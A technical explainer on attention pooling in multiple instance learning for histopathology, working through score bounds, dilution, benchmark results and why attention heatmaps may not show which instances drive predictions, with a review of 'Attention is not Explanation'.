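A later experiment suggests that the hyperbolic tangent matters more than the gate. Krishnakumar, Baglio and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Learning Machines for Attention-based Multiple Instance Learning in Whole-Slide Image Classification*, tried to detect erythroblasts, which are immature red blood cells. Each bag held between 1 and 30 images of single cells, and each positive bag held exactly one erythroblast. They modified the 2018 model to average the vectors $\tanh(Vh_k)$ instead of the embeddings. Over 20 random splits of the data, gating made no significant difference. Removing the hyperbolic tangent lowered performance by 4 to 5% and made it vary more between splits. However, they removed it from both the scores and the averaged vectors, so the drop may not be due to the attention weights alone.

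### A ceiling on the scores

Every entry of $\tanh(Vh_k)$ lies between −1 and 1, so every score lies between $-W$ and $W$, where $W$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $w$. Two scores therefore differ by at most $2W$, and the larger weight is at most $e^{2W}$ times the smaller. In the example above, $W = 2 + 1 = 3$, so no instance can have more than about 403 times the weight of another. Gating does not raise this limit, because it only multiplies the entries by numbers between 0 and 1.

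A lemma in *Sessa* (2026), a paper on sequence models, bounds the weights of any softmax whose scores have a limited spread. For this model, it implies that every weight in a bag of $n$ instances lies between $e^{-2W}/n$ and $e^{2W}/n$. With $W = 3$, no patch in a bag of 10,000 can have a weight above about 0.04, whatever the patch shows.

How much this limit matters depends on the trained values of $w$. If $w$ has 128 entries with an average absolute value of 0.1, then $W$ is 12.8 and the largest possible ratio is about $10^{11}$, which is too large to be a constraint in practice. Anyone with access to a trained model can calculate $W$ by adding up the absolute values of the entries.

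### Proportions without counts

We can also write the pooled vector as a ratio of two sums, which makes attention pooling a special case of Deep Sets whose head begins with a division:

$$z = \frac{\sum_k e^{s_k} h_k}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

Adding a second copy of every instance to the bag does not change $z$. Each score depends only on its own instance's embedding, so the scores stay the same, both sums double, and each copy gets half the original weight. Yu and Ha (2026), in *What Softmax Throws Away*, make the same calculation for any number of copies. *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering* (2018) gives the example of one picture with one cat and another with two. If all three detected cats have the same embedding, the weighted average is identical for both pictures, and no later step can recover the number of cats.

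The average keeps proportions but not counts. If a tumour patch and a healthy patch have equal scores, the tumour patch gets half the weight in a bag with one of each, and tumour patches get two thirds in a bag with two of them and one healthy patch. But if a bag with 50 tumour patches among 10,000 is ten copies of a bag with 5 among 1,000, both bags have the same average.

Ilse and colleagues made the weights sum to one so that the pooled vector would not depend on the size of the bag. This loses nothing under the standard assumption of multiple instance learning, because duplicating every instance in a bag never changes whether it contains a key instance. Ignoring bag size is a drawback when the label depends on a count, such as the number of dividing cells in a sample. One remedy is to give the head the bag size as an extra input, so that it can combine a proportion with a total.

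Yu and Ha instead replace the denominator, the sum of the exponentiated scores, with $\big(\sum_k e^{p s_k}\big)^{1/p}$, where $p$ is slightly above 1. Repeating the bag $r$ times then multiplies the pooled vector by $r^{1-1/p}$. With $p = 1.1$, doubling the bag makes the vector 6.5% longer without changing its direction. They tested the change mainly on networks that predict future links in a graph, where it improved predictions in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. In another application, a later layer that rescaled its input to a standard size erased the added information.

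### Dilution in large bags

The denominator grows with every instance, including the irrelevant ones. Suppose one patch has a score of 5 and all the others have a score of 0. Since $e^5$ is about 148, the patch's weight among 100 others is $148/(148+100)$, or 0.60. Among 10,000 others, the same patch with the same score has a weight of $148/(148+10{,}000)$, or 0.015.

To keep a weight of 0.60 among 10,000 others, the patch would need a score of 9.6. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) gives the general rule that the gap between relevant and irrelevant scores must grow with the logarithm of the number of items. If the scores stay within fixed limits, the gap cannot keep growing, and Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that every weight then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the bag grows.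 They also trained a small attention network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It concentrated its weight on the right item in sets of that size, but as they repeatedly doubled the number of items, the weights became more nearly equal.

Dilution depends on the proportion of relevant patches, not on the size of the bag itself. If 100 tumour patches score 5 and 10,000 healthy patches score 0, the tumour patches together again get 0.60 of the weight. This bag is the smaller one above copied 100 times, so its pooled vector is also the same. A model is most vulnerable to dilution when a large slide has a single small tumour, or when it was trained on small bags but has to classify large ones.

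Training on large bags can also push the scores far apart. *ASMIL* (2026) reports that attention on whole slides concentrates too heavily on a few patches, which harms both accuracy on new slides and interpretability. It attributes this to the softmax's exponential sensitivity to scores and proposes a normalised sigmoid instead. In the softmax, adding 5 to a patch's score multiplies its numerator by about 148, so a few high-scoring patches can take most of the weight.

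In Krishnakumar and colleagues' experiment with a single erythroblast, every model became less accurate as the bags grew. With an encoder trained only on everyday photographs, the attention models' AUC fell below 0.80 for bags of more than seven cells. *AUC*, the area under the curve, is the probability that a model ranks a random positive bag above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Dilution may have contributed to the decline, but the team trained and tested at each bag size, which let the scores adapt. The decline may also have occurred because larger bags contain more cells that look like erythroblasts.

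### Old benchmarks and bags of digits

Ilse and colleagues first tried five long-used benchmark datasets. In two of them, Musk1 and Musk2, a bag is a molecule and its instances are the shapes the molecule can take. The molecule has the desired effect if at least one shape binds to the target. In the other three, a bag is a photograph divided into segments, and the task is to detect a fox, a tiger or an elephant, depending on the dataset. Each dataset is small, with 92 to 200 bags. The table lists accuracy averaged over five runs of ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set.

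| Dataset | Attention | Gated attention | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk1 | 0.892 | 0.900 | 0.909 |
| Musk2 | 0.858 | 0.863 | 0.903 |
| Fox | 0.615 | 0.603 | 0.630 |
| Tiger | 0.839 | 0.845 | 0.860 |
| Elephant | 0.868 | 0.857 | 0.872 |

Neither version scores highest on any dataset, but most of the gaps are small relative to the standard errors of about 0.02 to 0.05. Ilse and colleagues claim only that their method is comparable with the best. They did not expect neural networks to do especially well on these datasets, which come with ready-made features and so leave no encoder to train.

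They built a harder test, MNIST-BAGS, from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A bag is positive if it contains at least one 9, which is easy to confuse with a 4 or 7. The bags held 10, 50 or 100 images on average, and the training sets ranged from 50 to 500 bags. For each bag size, they tested every method on the same 1,000 bags. All figures in the next table are AUC.

| Pooling | Size 10, 50 training bags | Size 50, 50 training bags | Size 100, 50 training bags | Size 10, 500 training bags |
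|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance scores, maximum | 0.553 | 0.576 | 0.543 | 0.986 |
| Instance scores, mean | 0.663 | 0.737 | 0.842 | 0.712 |
| Embeddings, maximum | 0.713 | 0.872 | 0.977 | 0.986 |
| Embeddings, mean | 0.695 | 0.841 | 0.959 | 0.984 |
| Attention | 0.768 | 0.967 | 0.996 | 0.986 |
| Gated attention | 0.753 | 0.920 | 0.998 | 0.987 |

Attention helps most when training data is scarce. With 150 training bags of ten digits, the maximum of instance scores, at 0.960, is already slightly ahead of both attention models, and with 500, every method except the mean of instance scores performs about equally well. Ilse and colleagues attribute the advantage with few bags to the attention weights, which also scale the training signal the encoder receives from each instance, so the encoder learns mainly from instances with high weights.

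Larger bags made the task easier, the opposite of what happened with the erythroblasts. A negative label applies to every image in the bag, so a negative bag of 100 contains about 11 labeled examples of each digit other than 9. Positive bags could contain several 9s, and a positive bag of 100 would have around ten if all ten digits were about equally common. MNIST-BAGS is therefore a weak test of whether the model can find one rare instance in a large bag.

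### Breast and colon tissue

The two medical datasets are small by current standards, and neither uses whole slides. The breast cancer set has 58 images of 896 by 768 pixels, each labelled benign or malignant. Ilse and colleagues cut each image into 672 patches and discarded those that were mostly white.

The colon set has 100 images. Earlier researchers had marked most of the cell nuclei in them, 22,444 in all, and classified each by type. The patches are centred on these marked nuclei, so each image has about 224 patches on average. A bag is positive if it contains at least one epithelial nucleus. Colon cancer starts in epithelial cells, but healthy colon tissue has them too, so the network learns to recognise a cell type rather than cancer.

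| Pooling | Breast: accuracy | Breast: AUC | Colon: accuracy | Colon: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance scores, maximum | 0.614 | 0.612 | 0.842 | 0.914 |
| Instance scores, mean | 0.672 | 0.719 | 0.772 | 0.866 |
| Embeddings, maximum | 0.607 | 0.650 | 0.824 | 0.918 |
| Embeddings, mean | 0.741 | 0.796 | 0.860 | 0.940 |
| Attention | 0.745 | 0.775 | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| Gated attention | 0.755 | 0.799 | 0.898 | 0.968 |

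Ilse and colleagues write that their approach outperforms all other methods on these data. The claim is fair for the colon images, where its AUC is 0.968 against 0.940 for the mean of embeddings, with standard errors of about 0.01. The claim is doubtful for the breast images. Gated attention leads the mean by 0.003 in AUC, far less than the standard errors of 0.020 and 0.012, and plain attention does worse than the mean. Gated attention's lead in accuracy, 0.755 against 0.741, amounts to less than one image out of 58. Its lead is wider in recall, the share of malignant images that the model catches, at 0.731 against 0.654. Ilse and colleagues stress recall because a missed cancer can be fatal, but these figures also have standard errors of about 0.05.

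### The evidence for interpretability

Ilse and colleagues make strong claims for the weights. They write in the abstract that the weights give "insight into the contribution of each instance to the bag label", and they conclude from the colon experiment that the weights can produce "a reliable heatmap". Their evidence consists of examples. One is a bag of 13 digits that the network correctly classified as positive, with high weights on all the 9s. The appendix adds a negative bag, a bag with a single 9 and another with several.

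For the colon data, they rescaled the attention weights to run from 0 to 1, multiplied each patch by its weight, and compared the result with a picture of the patches that were actually epithelial. They saw "a substantial matching". They also drew maps from the network that takes the maximum of instance scores, which tended to mark only a few of the epithelial patches. This is unsurprising, since that network needs only one high score to call a bag positive. The paper includes only a few such comparisons, all with colon images.

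Ilse et al. give no score for how well the weights separate key instances from the rest, although they could have calculated one from the known labels of every digit in MNIST-BAGS and the known types of the classified nuclei in the colon images. They could have ranked the instances in each positive bag by weight and reported how often a key instance came above another instance. Without such a score, a reader cannot tell whether the examples are typical or what happens in bags that the network gets wrong. Later researchers measured this on bags with known key instances and on whole slides.

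Even a perfect match would not show that the weights are faithful, and Ilse and colleagues did not remove patches or change their weights to test that.

### A baseline in 2026

Pathology researchers now call the model ABMIL, for attention-based multiple instance learning, and still compare new methods with it. In 2018, Ilse and colleagues trained the encoder together with the pooling step. Today, researchers usually turn patches into embeddings with a large encoder already trained on many tissue images. They keep this encoder fixed and train only the pooling step and the head on the slide labels. The attention weights therefore no longer affect how the encoder is trained, an effect that Ilse and colleagues used to explain the good results with few bags.

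ABMIL is one of nine existing models to which *GCE-MIL* (Li and Su, 2026) adds its own method for selecting evidence. The paper also uses a trained ABMIL to study whether different groups of patches from one slide can each support the same prediction. It reports these AUC values for classification before adding the method.

| Task | ABMIL | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| BRACS, seven types of breast lesion | 0.864 | 0.919 |
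| NSCLC, two types of lung cancer | 0.948 | 0.975 |
| PANDA, grading of prostate cancer | 0.925 | 0.932 |
| BRCA, two types of breast cancer | 0.803 | 0.846 |

ABMIL has the lowest AUC of the nine on every task except PANDA. It does better in *Pretraining Multiple Instance Learning Networks with Multi-Teacher Distillation* (2026), which compares nine pooling networks on 15 tasks using embeddings from the same fixed encoder. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. With ordinary training, ABMIL reached 81.2% on three brain tumour tasks, where the best network reached 82.7%, and 50.9% on two breast lesion tasks, where the best reached 57.9%. On both groups of tasks it beat TransMIL, a more complex network that uses self-attention between patches.

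It also needs little memory. For a slide with 30,000 patches, ABMIL used about 0.24 GiB of GPU memory, compared with 3.3 GiB for TransMIL. TITAN, a large pretrained model that processes whole slides, ran out of memory on a 48 GB card on slides with more than 15,000 patches.

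## What one attention weight says about the output: a worked calculation

An attention weight of 0.61 on a patch means that the patch's embedding gets 61% of the total weight in the pooled average. It doesn't determine how the head responds to that embedding. We can calculate exactly how the weight relates to the output in the simplest case, where the encoder processes each instance alone and the head is a single linear layer with one output. Such a head multiplies each entry of its input by a learned coefficient, sums the products and adds a constant.

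Let $v_k$, the *value* of instance $k$, be the number the head gives for that instance's embedding alone. Because the weights sum to one, applying the head to the averaged embeddings gives the same result as averaging the values:

$$s = \sum_k a_k v_k$$

Here $s$ without an index is the output, while $s_k$ is still an attention score. *Understanding Attention for Text Classification* (Sun and Lu, 2020) uses the same formula for texts and calls $v_k$ the "polarity score" of a word.

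Take an invented bag of four patches, where a positive output means tumour and a negative one means healthy tissue.

| Instance | Attention score | Attention weight | Value | Weight times value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.610 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.225 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.083 | −1 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.083 | −1 | −0.08 |

The last column adds up to the output, 0.81. A heatmap would show instance 1 in red and instance 2 in a much paler colour.

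### Contribution

The product $a_k v_k$ is the *contribution* of instance $k$. Instance 2 contributes more than twice as much as instance 1, although its weight is only slightly more than a third as large. Instances 3 and 4 count against the prediction, but their weights cannot show this because attention weights are always positive.

In trained networks too, an input with a large weight can contribute little to the output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) examined the 2018 language model BERT, which earlier researchers had noticed gives very large weights to the marker between two passages. When Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of the vector it applies to, the marker's apparent importance mostly disappeared. For these markers, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tended to go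 with short vectors. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Length is a cruder measure than $v_k$, however, because a long vector still has a value of zero if its entries, multiplied by the head's coefficients, sum to zero.

Contributions also have a weakness, because they depend on whether the values include the head's constant. Suppose the constant is 1. The values above include it. If we instead leave it out and add it at the end, the values become −0.5, 2, −2 and −2, and the contributions become −0.31, 0.45, −0.17 and −0.17. The output is still 0.81, but instance 1 now counts against tumour. A contribution therefore needs a stated baseline, a value that counts as "no evidence".

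### Deleting an instance

Deletion avoids this problem, because it compares two outputs of the same model. If we take instance $k$ out of the bag, the other scores stay the same and the remaining weights, which add up to $1-a_k$, grow until they sum to one again. The new output is

$$s_{-k} = \frac{s - a_k v_k}{1-a_k},$$

and subtracting it from the old one gives

$$s - s_{-k} = \frac{a_k}{1-a_k}\,(v_k - s).$$

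The effect of an instance depends on its weight and on how far its value lies from the bag's output.

| Deleted instance | $a_k/(1-a_k)$ | $v_k - s$ | Output after deletion | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | −0.31 | 1.30 | +0.49 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 2.19 | 0.18 | −0.63 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.09 | −1.81 | 0.98 | +0.16 |

Deleting instance 1, the most attended instance, makes the model more confident of tumour. Its value of 0.5 is positive but below the attention-weighted average $s$ of 0.81, so its large weight pulls the average down. Slightly increasing its attention score would also lower the output, since the derivative of $s$ with respect to an instance's attention score $s_k$ is $a_k(v_k - s)$, which is −0.19 for instance 1.

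These derivatives always add up to zero across a bag, so unless all the values in the bag are equal, deleting at least one instance raises the output and deleting at least one other lowers it.

An instance with a value of zero can also affect the output. If instance 1 had a value of 0 instead of 0.5, the output would be 0.51, but deleting the instance would still raise it to 1.30, because its 61% weight dilutes the other instances in the average. The result is different for LIME, an explanation method that swaps random words for a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) analyse a one-layer attention network with a linear head and point out that a word whose value is zero loses its influence on LIME, whatever its weight.

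### The same formula in language models

Engineers use the deletion formula to save memory. A language model stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token, and for long texts this store, the *KV cache*, can take up more memory than the model's parameters. Phi-3-mini, for example, needs about 48 GB to store 128,000 tokens and about 7 GB for its parameters (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, *DropKV*, 2026). To shrink the cache, software deletes the tokens that seem least important, and many methods judge importance by attention weight alone.

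In *CAOTE*, Goel, Park and colleagues (2025) instead ranked tokens by how much deleting each one changes the attention output, using the formula above with vectors in place of single values. They added this ranking to three existing methods that use only attention weights. On a collection of 16 long-text tasks, H2O improved by more than 30%, and the other two methods improved overall. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) also concludes from the formula that a token matters only if it gets a noticeable weight and its value vector differs from the current output.

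These results are decent practical evidence that attention weights alone are a poor guide to what a network can do without. But they concern only the output of single attention layers, and the ranking ignores the direction of the change.

Zhang and colleagues also give the formula for deleting a whole set $J$ of tokens at once. For our bag it reads

$$s - s_{-J} = \frac{\sum_{k \in J} a_k (v_k - s)}{1 - \sum_{k \in J} a_k}.$$

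Deleting instances 1 and 2 together leaves two patches, each with a value of −1, so the output falls by 1.81 to −1. Deleting them separately changed the output by +0.49 and −0.63, which add up to a fall of only 0.14. Even with a linear head, the effects of single deletions do not add up to the effect of a joint deletion.

For a given number of tokens, finding the set whose deletion changes the output least is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Zhang and colleagues therefore delete the tokens with the smallest individual effects. They prove that this choice is within a constant factor of the best one if the candidate tokens have small weights and change the output in broadly the same direction. Instances 1 and 2 meet neither condition.

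### Many sets of weights, one output

Different weights can produce the same output. The weights for $K$ instances start with $K$ degrees of freedom. Requiring them to sum to one removes one, and requiring $\sum_k a_k v_k$ to equal 0.81 removes at most one more, which leaves at least $K-2$, or two for our bag. The weights must also stay positive, but softmax weights are all above zero, so small enough changes in any remaining direction keep them positive.

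To find such a direction, we need changes to the weights that sum to zero and still sum to zero when each is multiplied by its corresponding value. The changes (−8, 3, 2.5, 2.5) satisfy both conditions. Adding 0.07 times these changes to the weights gives the following bag.

| Instance | Value | Original weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.610 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.225 | 0.435 |
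| 3 | −1 | 0.083 | 0.258 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.083 | 0.258 |
| Output | | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The most attended instance has become the least attended, and the output has not moved.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved the general result for self-attention. They call weights *identifiable* if the attention output determines them uniquely. With an output of $d$ numbers, the same counting leaves the weights at least $K-d-1$ degrees of freedom. In the BERT model they studied, $d$ is 64, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63. A slide with 10,000 patches and embeddings of 512 numbers leaves at least 9,487. All of these alternative weights produce the same pooled vector, so any head would give the same output for each of them.

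Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and call the remainder *effective attention*. In our bag, with its single output number, the effective attention weights are 0.036, 0.217, −0.072 and −0.072. These are the values multiplied by 0.072, so the differences between the original weights are lost. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects that effective attention is hard to interpret because it can be negative and need not sum to one. Brunner and colleagues had acknowledged this, and thought that the signs might be useful.

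A network cannot always produce the alternative weights that the mathematics allows. The definition in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts only weights that the network's scoring step can produce. If instances 3 and 4 had identical embeddings, for example, any scoring network would have to give them equal weights. The alternative above passes that test, but the same attention network has to score the instances of every bag, and a change that is harmless in this bag may ruin the prediction for another. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started an argument over this point by searching for alternative weights in trained text classifiers.

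### The same model with equal weights

It is also possible to change the weights for every bag at once without changing a single prediction. The construction is plain algebra and starts from the ratio of two sums to which attention pooling reduces. Let a new encoder output two things for each instance, the embedding multiplied by its exponentiated score and the exponentiated score itself:

$$\phi(x_k) = \big(e^{s_k} h_k,\; e^{s_k}\big)$$

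The new model pools these with an ordinary mean, so each instance has a weight of $1/K$. The head divides the first part of the mean by the second. The factor $1/K$ cancels, and the result is the original pooled vector. The new head then does the same computation on this vector as the old one did. We can check this on the four patches by using the values in place of the embeddings. The exponentiated scores are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, with a mean of 3.027. Multiplied by the values, they are 3.69, 8.15, −1 and −1, with a mean of 2.462. Dividing 2.462 by 3.027 gives 0.81 again, but the heatmap now shows 0.25 for every patch.

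Ilse and colleagues come close to this observation when they say that the weights and embeddings are both part of the function applied to each instance. Strictly, that function can include the exponentiated scores but not the normalized weights, because the softmax denominator depends on the whole bag.

The pooling weights can also be unequal. For any positive number $c_k$ that a network can compute from instance $k$ alone, we can divide both parts of $\phi(x_k)$ by $c_k$ and pool with weights proportional to $c_k$. The division in the head again recovers the original pooled vector. If the values of $c_k$ are 1, 1, 9 and 9, the pooling weights are 0.05, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.45. The heatmap then highlights the two patches that are evidence against tumour, but the model's output is still 0.81.

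All these models give identical outputs for every bag, including bags with instances removed, so deleting an instance has the same effect in each. Only their heatmaps differ. The function alone therefore does not determine the attention weights, which also depend on how the network computes that function (its *parameterisation*). Editing the weights in the original network would still generally change its output. A heatmap can accurately record the weights, but to tell which patches the output depends on, we also need to know something about the values.

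### When the weight does track the effect

Contributions are proportional to the weights if all the attended instances have similar values with the same sign and the background has values near zero. Suppose the four patches keep their weights but have values of 3, 3, 0 and 0.

| Instance | Attention weight | Value | Contribution | Change in output if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.610 | 3 | 1.83 | −0.78 |
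| 2 | 0.225 | 3 | 0.67 | −0.14 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 | +0.23 |

Here the heatmap correctly ranks the patches by contribution and by how much deleting each one lowers the output. It would not correctly rank them by the absolute size of the change, because deleting a background patch changes the output more than deleting instance 2 does. In a bag with thousands of background patches, each would have a tiny weight and a correspondingly small effect.

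If several similar patches hold nearly all the weight, deleting one of them hardly changes the output, even when the ranking is right, because its weight passes to the others.

Training may push a model towards these conditions, but not reliably. Sun and Lu analysed how scores and values develop in a simple text classifier, assuming that each word is positive, negative or neutral. If the scores are scaled suitably, words strongly tied to either class should get higher attention scores than neutral words, whose values stay near zero. The heatmap then highlights influential words but cannot show which class they favour. If the factor that divides the scores is too large, positive and negative words are likely to get scores of opposite sign, and words that strongly favour one of the classes can get very little weight.

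When the head is linear, software can apply it to each embedding separately and colour the slide by contribution or deletion effect. This takes little extra computation and doesn't require assuming that the conditions hold.

### Nonlinear heads

Adding a sigmoid after the linear layer turns the output into a probability, which changes the sizes of the effects but not their direction. The output of 0.81 becomes a probability of 69%. Deleting instance 1 raises it to 79%, and deleting instance 2 lowers it to 55%. If the output were 8 instead, the same shifts in output would barely change the probability, which would already be above 99.9%.

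A head with hidden layers is a bigger problem, because its output for an average of embeddings is no longer the average of its outputs for each one. Suppose two patches have embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 2) and equal weights, and the head multiplies the two entries of its input. The head outputs 0 for each patch alone, so both values $v_k$ are zero. The average embedding is (1, 1), for which the head outputs 1, and deleting either patch reduces that output to 0. The output therefore depends on having both patches, which the values $v_k$ don't show.

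The deletion formula still holds for the pooled vector, which shifts by $\frac{a_k}{1-a_k}(h_k - z)$. If the shift is small, as it usually is for one patch among thousands, we can estimate its effect on the output from the head's gradient at $z$. For the two patches above, that estimate is zero but the true effect is 1, because the shift is too large for a linear approximation.

One way to avoid the problem is to classify each instance before averaging, as instance-level networks do. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes *conjunctive pooling*, which multiplies each instance's score by its attention weight, so the output remains a sum of contributions even if the classifier is nonlinear.

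In ordinary attention models, extra layers seem to make the weights less reliable. Liu and colleagues, in their 2022 study of faithfulness violations, added nonlinear layers to text classifiers and tested them on two sets of reviews. With more layers, removing the word with the largest weight more often raised the model's confidence.

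## Attention is not Explanation, and the reply to it

The last section used invented numbers to show what can go wrong with a heatmap. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace measured how often this happens in trained networks for text. They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Neither held consistently, and they advised researchers to stop treating standard attention as an explanation.

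Jain and Wallace open with a negative movie review that a network gave a 0.01 probability of being positive. Judging by the attention heatmap, the word "waste" seemed largely responsible. They then found other attention weights, centred on "was", for which the same network also gave 0.01.

### Ten datasets and two encoders

Seven of the ten datasets are for classifying text into two classes. SST and IMDB contain positive and negative movie reviews. The other five contain tweets that may mention a drug's side effects, newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups), world or business news (AG News), and two sets of hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words each. One set is for recognising diabetes and the other for telling acute from chronic anemia. CNN and bAbI are for answering questions about a text, and SNLI is for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts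 it or does neither.

The main encoder is a *BiLSTM*, a recurrent network that processes a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word, called a contextual embedding. The attention layer uses the same hyperbolic-tangent formula as the plain 2018 model, with an extra term for the question or second sentence where there is one. The head is a single layer.

For contrast, Jain and Wallace also used an encoder that processes each word separately. With attention pooling on top, this network ignores word order and has almost the same structure as the 2018 model with a patch-by-patch encoder. Jain and Wallace's network was about as accurate as the recurrent network on the classification tasks but much worse at answering questions.

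### Agreement with other measures of importance

The first test compares the attention weights with two other rankings of the words in a text. One uses *gradients*, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input. The other uses *leave-one-out* effects, which Jain and Wallace measured by removing one word at a time, running the network again and recording how far the prediction moved. Both rankings use only the size of a change, so the test covers how much a word matters but not which class it favours.

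"Attention is not Explanation" measured agreement between rankings of words with *Kendall's tau*. Tau is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of the pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The table gives the mean tau between the attention weights and each measure. The ranges cover the different classes or, for bAbI, three tasks.

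| Dataset | Recurrent encoder: gradients | Recurrent encoder: leave-one-out | Each word alone: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Drug tweets | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
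| CNN | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

With the recurrent encoder, the weights agree only modestly with both measures, and hardly at all on 20 Newsgroups. Agreement also varies a lot between texts. On SST the standard deviation of tau was about 0.2, so for some sentences the weights and the gradients were almost uncorrelated.

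Most words in a long text are irrelevant, and if their order in each ranking is arbitrary, they lower tau even when the rankings agree on the words that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this objection but doubt that it accounts for the whole result, because the same noise should affect any two rankings. Gradients and leave-one-out effects agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, except on SNLI. Jain and Wallace leave open the possibility that attention gets the top few words right.

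*Attention is not Explanation* also does not treat gradients or leave-one-out effects as the truth about a network, and it acknowledges that nobody has settled how high tau should be. Leave-one-out, at least, has a clear meaning. *Reading Why* (2026) tested several rankings on 1,000 text pairs and found that leave-one-out came within 0.3 percentage points of the best possible result at finding a single word whose deletion changes the answer. This result is nearly guaranteed, because the method tries every single-word deletion.

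### Why the order-independent encoder agrees better

When the encoder processed each word alone, tau between weights and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks. Jain and Wallace suspect that contextual embeddings cause the weaker correlation in the recurrent encoder. The network computes each weight for a vector that may contain information from every word, but the heatmap assigns that weight to one word.

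Part of the rise comes from how they defined the gradient, however. They held the attention weights fixed while calculating it, because they wanted to know how the output responds to a word while the network pays it the same attention as in the heatmap. As in the last section, let $v_t$ be the value of word $t$ and $s = \sum_t a_t v_t$ the output before the final sigmoid $\sigma$. If $v_t$ depends only on word $t$, the gradient for that word is

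$$\frac{\partial \sigma(s)}{\partial x_t} = \sigma'(s)\; a_t\; \frac{\partial v_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

The factor $\sigma'(s)$ is the same for every word, so the gradient is proportional to the attention weight times the sensitivity of the word's value. A word with six times the weight of another also has six times the gradient, unless their sensitivities differ. The formula itself therefore produces some agreement between the rankings. With a recurrent encoder, word $t$ also affects the values of other words, and the gradient becomes $\sigma'(s)\sum_j a_j\, \partial v_j/\partial x_t$, which need not follow $a_t$.

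The leave-one-out comparison avoids this problem because the network recomputes its weights after each deletion. The simple encoder again did much better, with an average tau about 0.375 higher than the recurrent encoder's. For the simple encoder, the deletion formula from the last section applies before the sigmoid. The weight appears in that formula because of how the network works, so this comparison is decent evidence that mixing information between words weakens the link between a word's weight and its effect.

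The weak correlations in "Attention is not Explanation" come from recurrent encoders, although its title suggests a verdict on attention in general. A slide network that encodes each patch separately is closer to the simple encoder, while one that uses self-attention between patches has the mixing that Jain and Wallace attribute the weak correlations to. Their experiments include no images, so the comparison is only a reason to expect stronger correlations in the first kind of network.

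### Shuffled weights

In the second test, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the attention weights among the words and left each word's embedding unchanged. They did this 100 times for each text and took the median change in the prediction. For the review with "waste", the median change was 0.006. In many other texts, one word had a large weight but shuffling made little difference to the prediction.

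Tutek and Šnajder later explained why. They gave the head the contextual embedding of one word at a time and found that most words led to nearly the same prediction as the whole text. In AG News texts that the network classified correctly, the average probability for a single word's vector was 0.89. If all the values $v_t$ are about equal, any weights that sum to one give about the same average, so shuffling them barely changes the prediction. In such a text the heatmap shows which words had the most weight, but almost any other word would have led to the same prediction.

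Shuffling did more damage in Tutek and Šnajder's own networks, where it lowered the *F1 score* by 5 points on SST, 13 on IMDB and 22 on Anemia. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of positive answers that are correct, and has a maximum of 100 points.) The weights mattered less with three recurrent layers instead of one, as the drop shrank from 5.0 to 0.7 points on SST and from 13.4 to 1.4 on IMDB. Tutek and Šnajder call the multi-layer experiments preliminary, but the results fit the idea that contextual mixing is responsible.

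### Weights found by search

The third test looks for the most different heatmap that leaves the prediction alone. For each text, Jain and Wallace searched for weights $\tilde a$ that solve

$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde a, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde a), \hat y(a)\big) \le \epsilon.$$

TVD, the *total variation distance*, measures the change in the prediction. With two classes, it is the amount by which each class's probability changes. The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers. JSD, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, measures how different two sets of weights are. It is 0 when the sets are identical and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when no word has weight in both. For comparison, the two sets of weights that gave the same output for the four patches in the last section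 have a JSD of 0.20, even though the most attended patch became the least attended.

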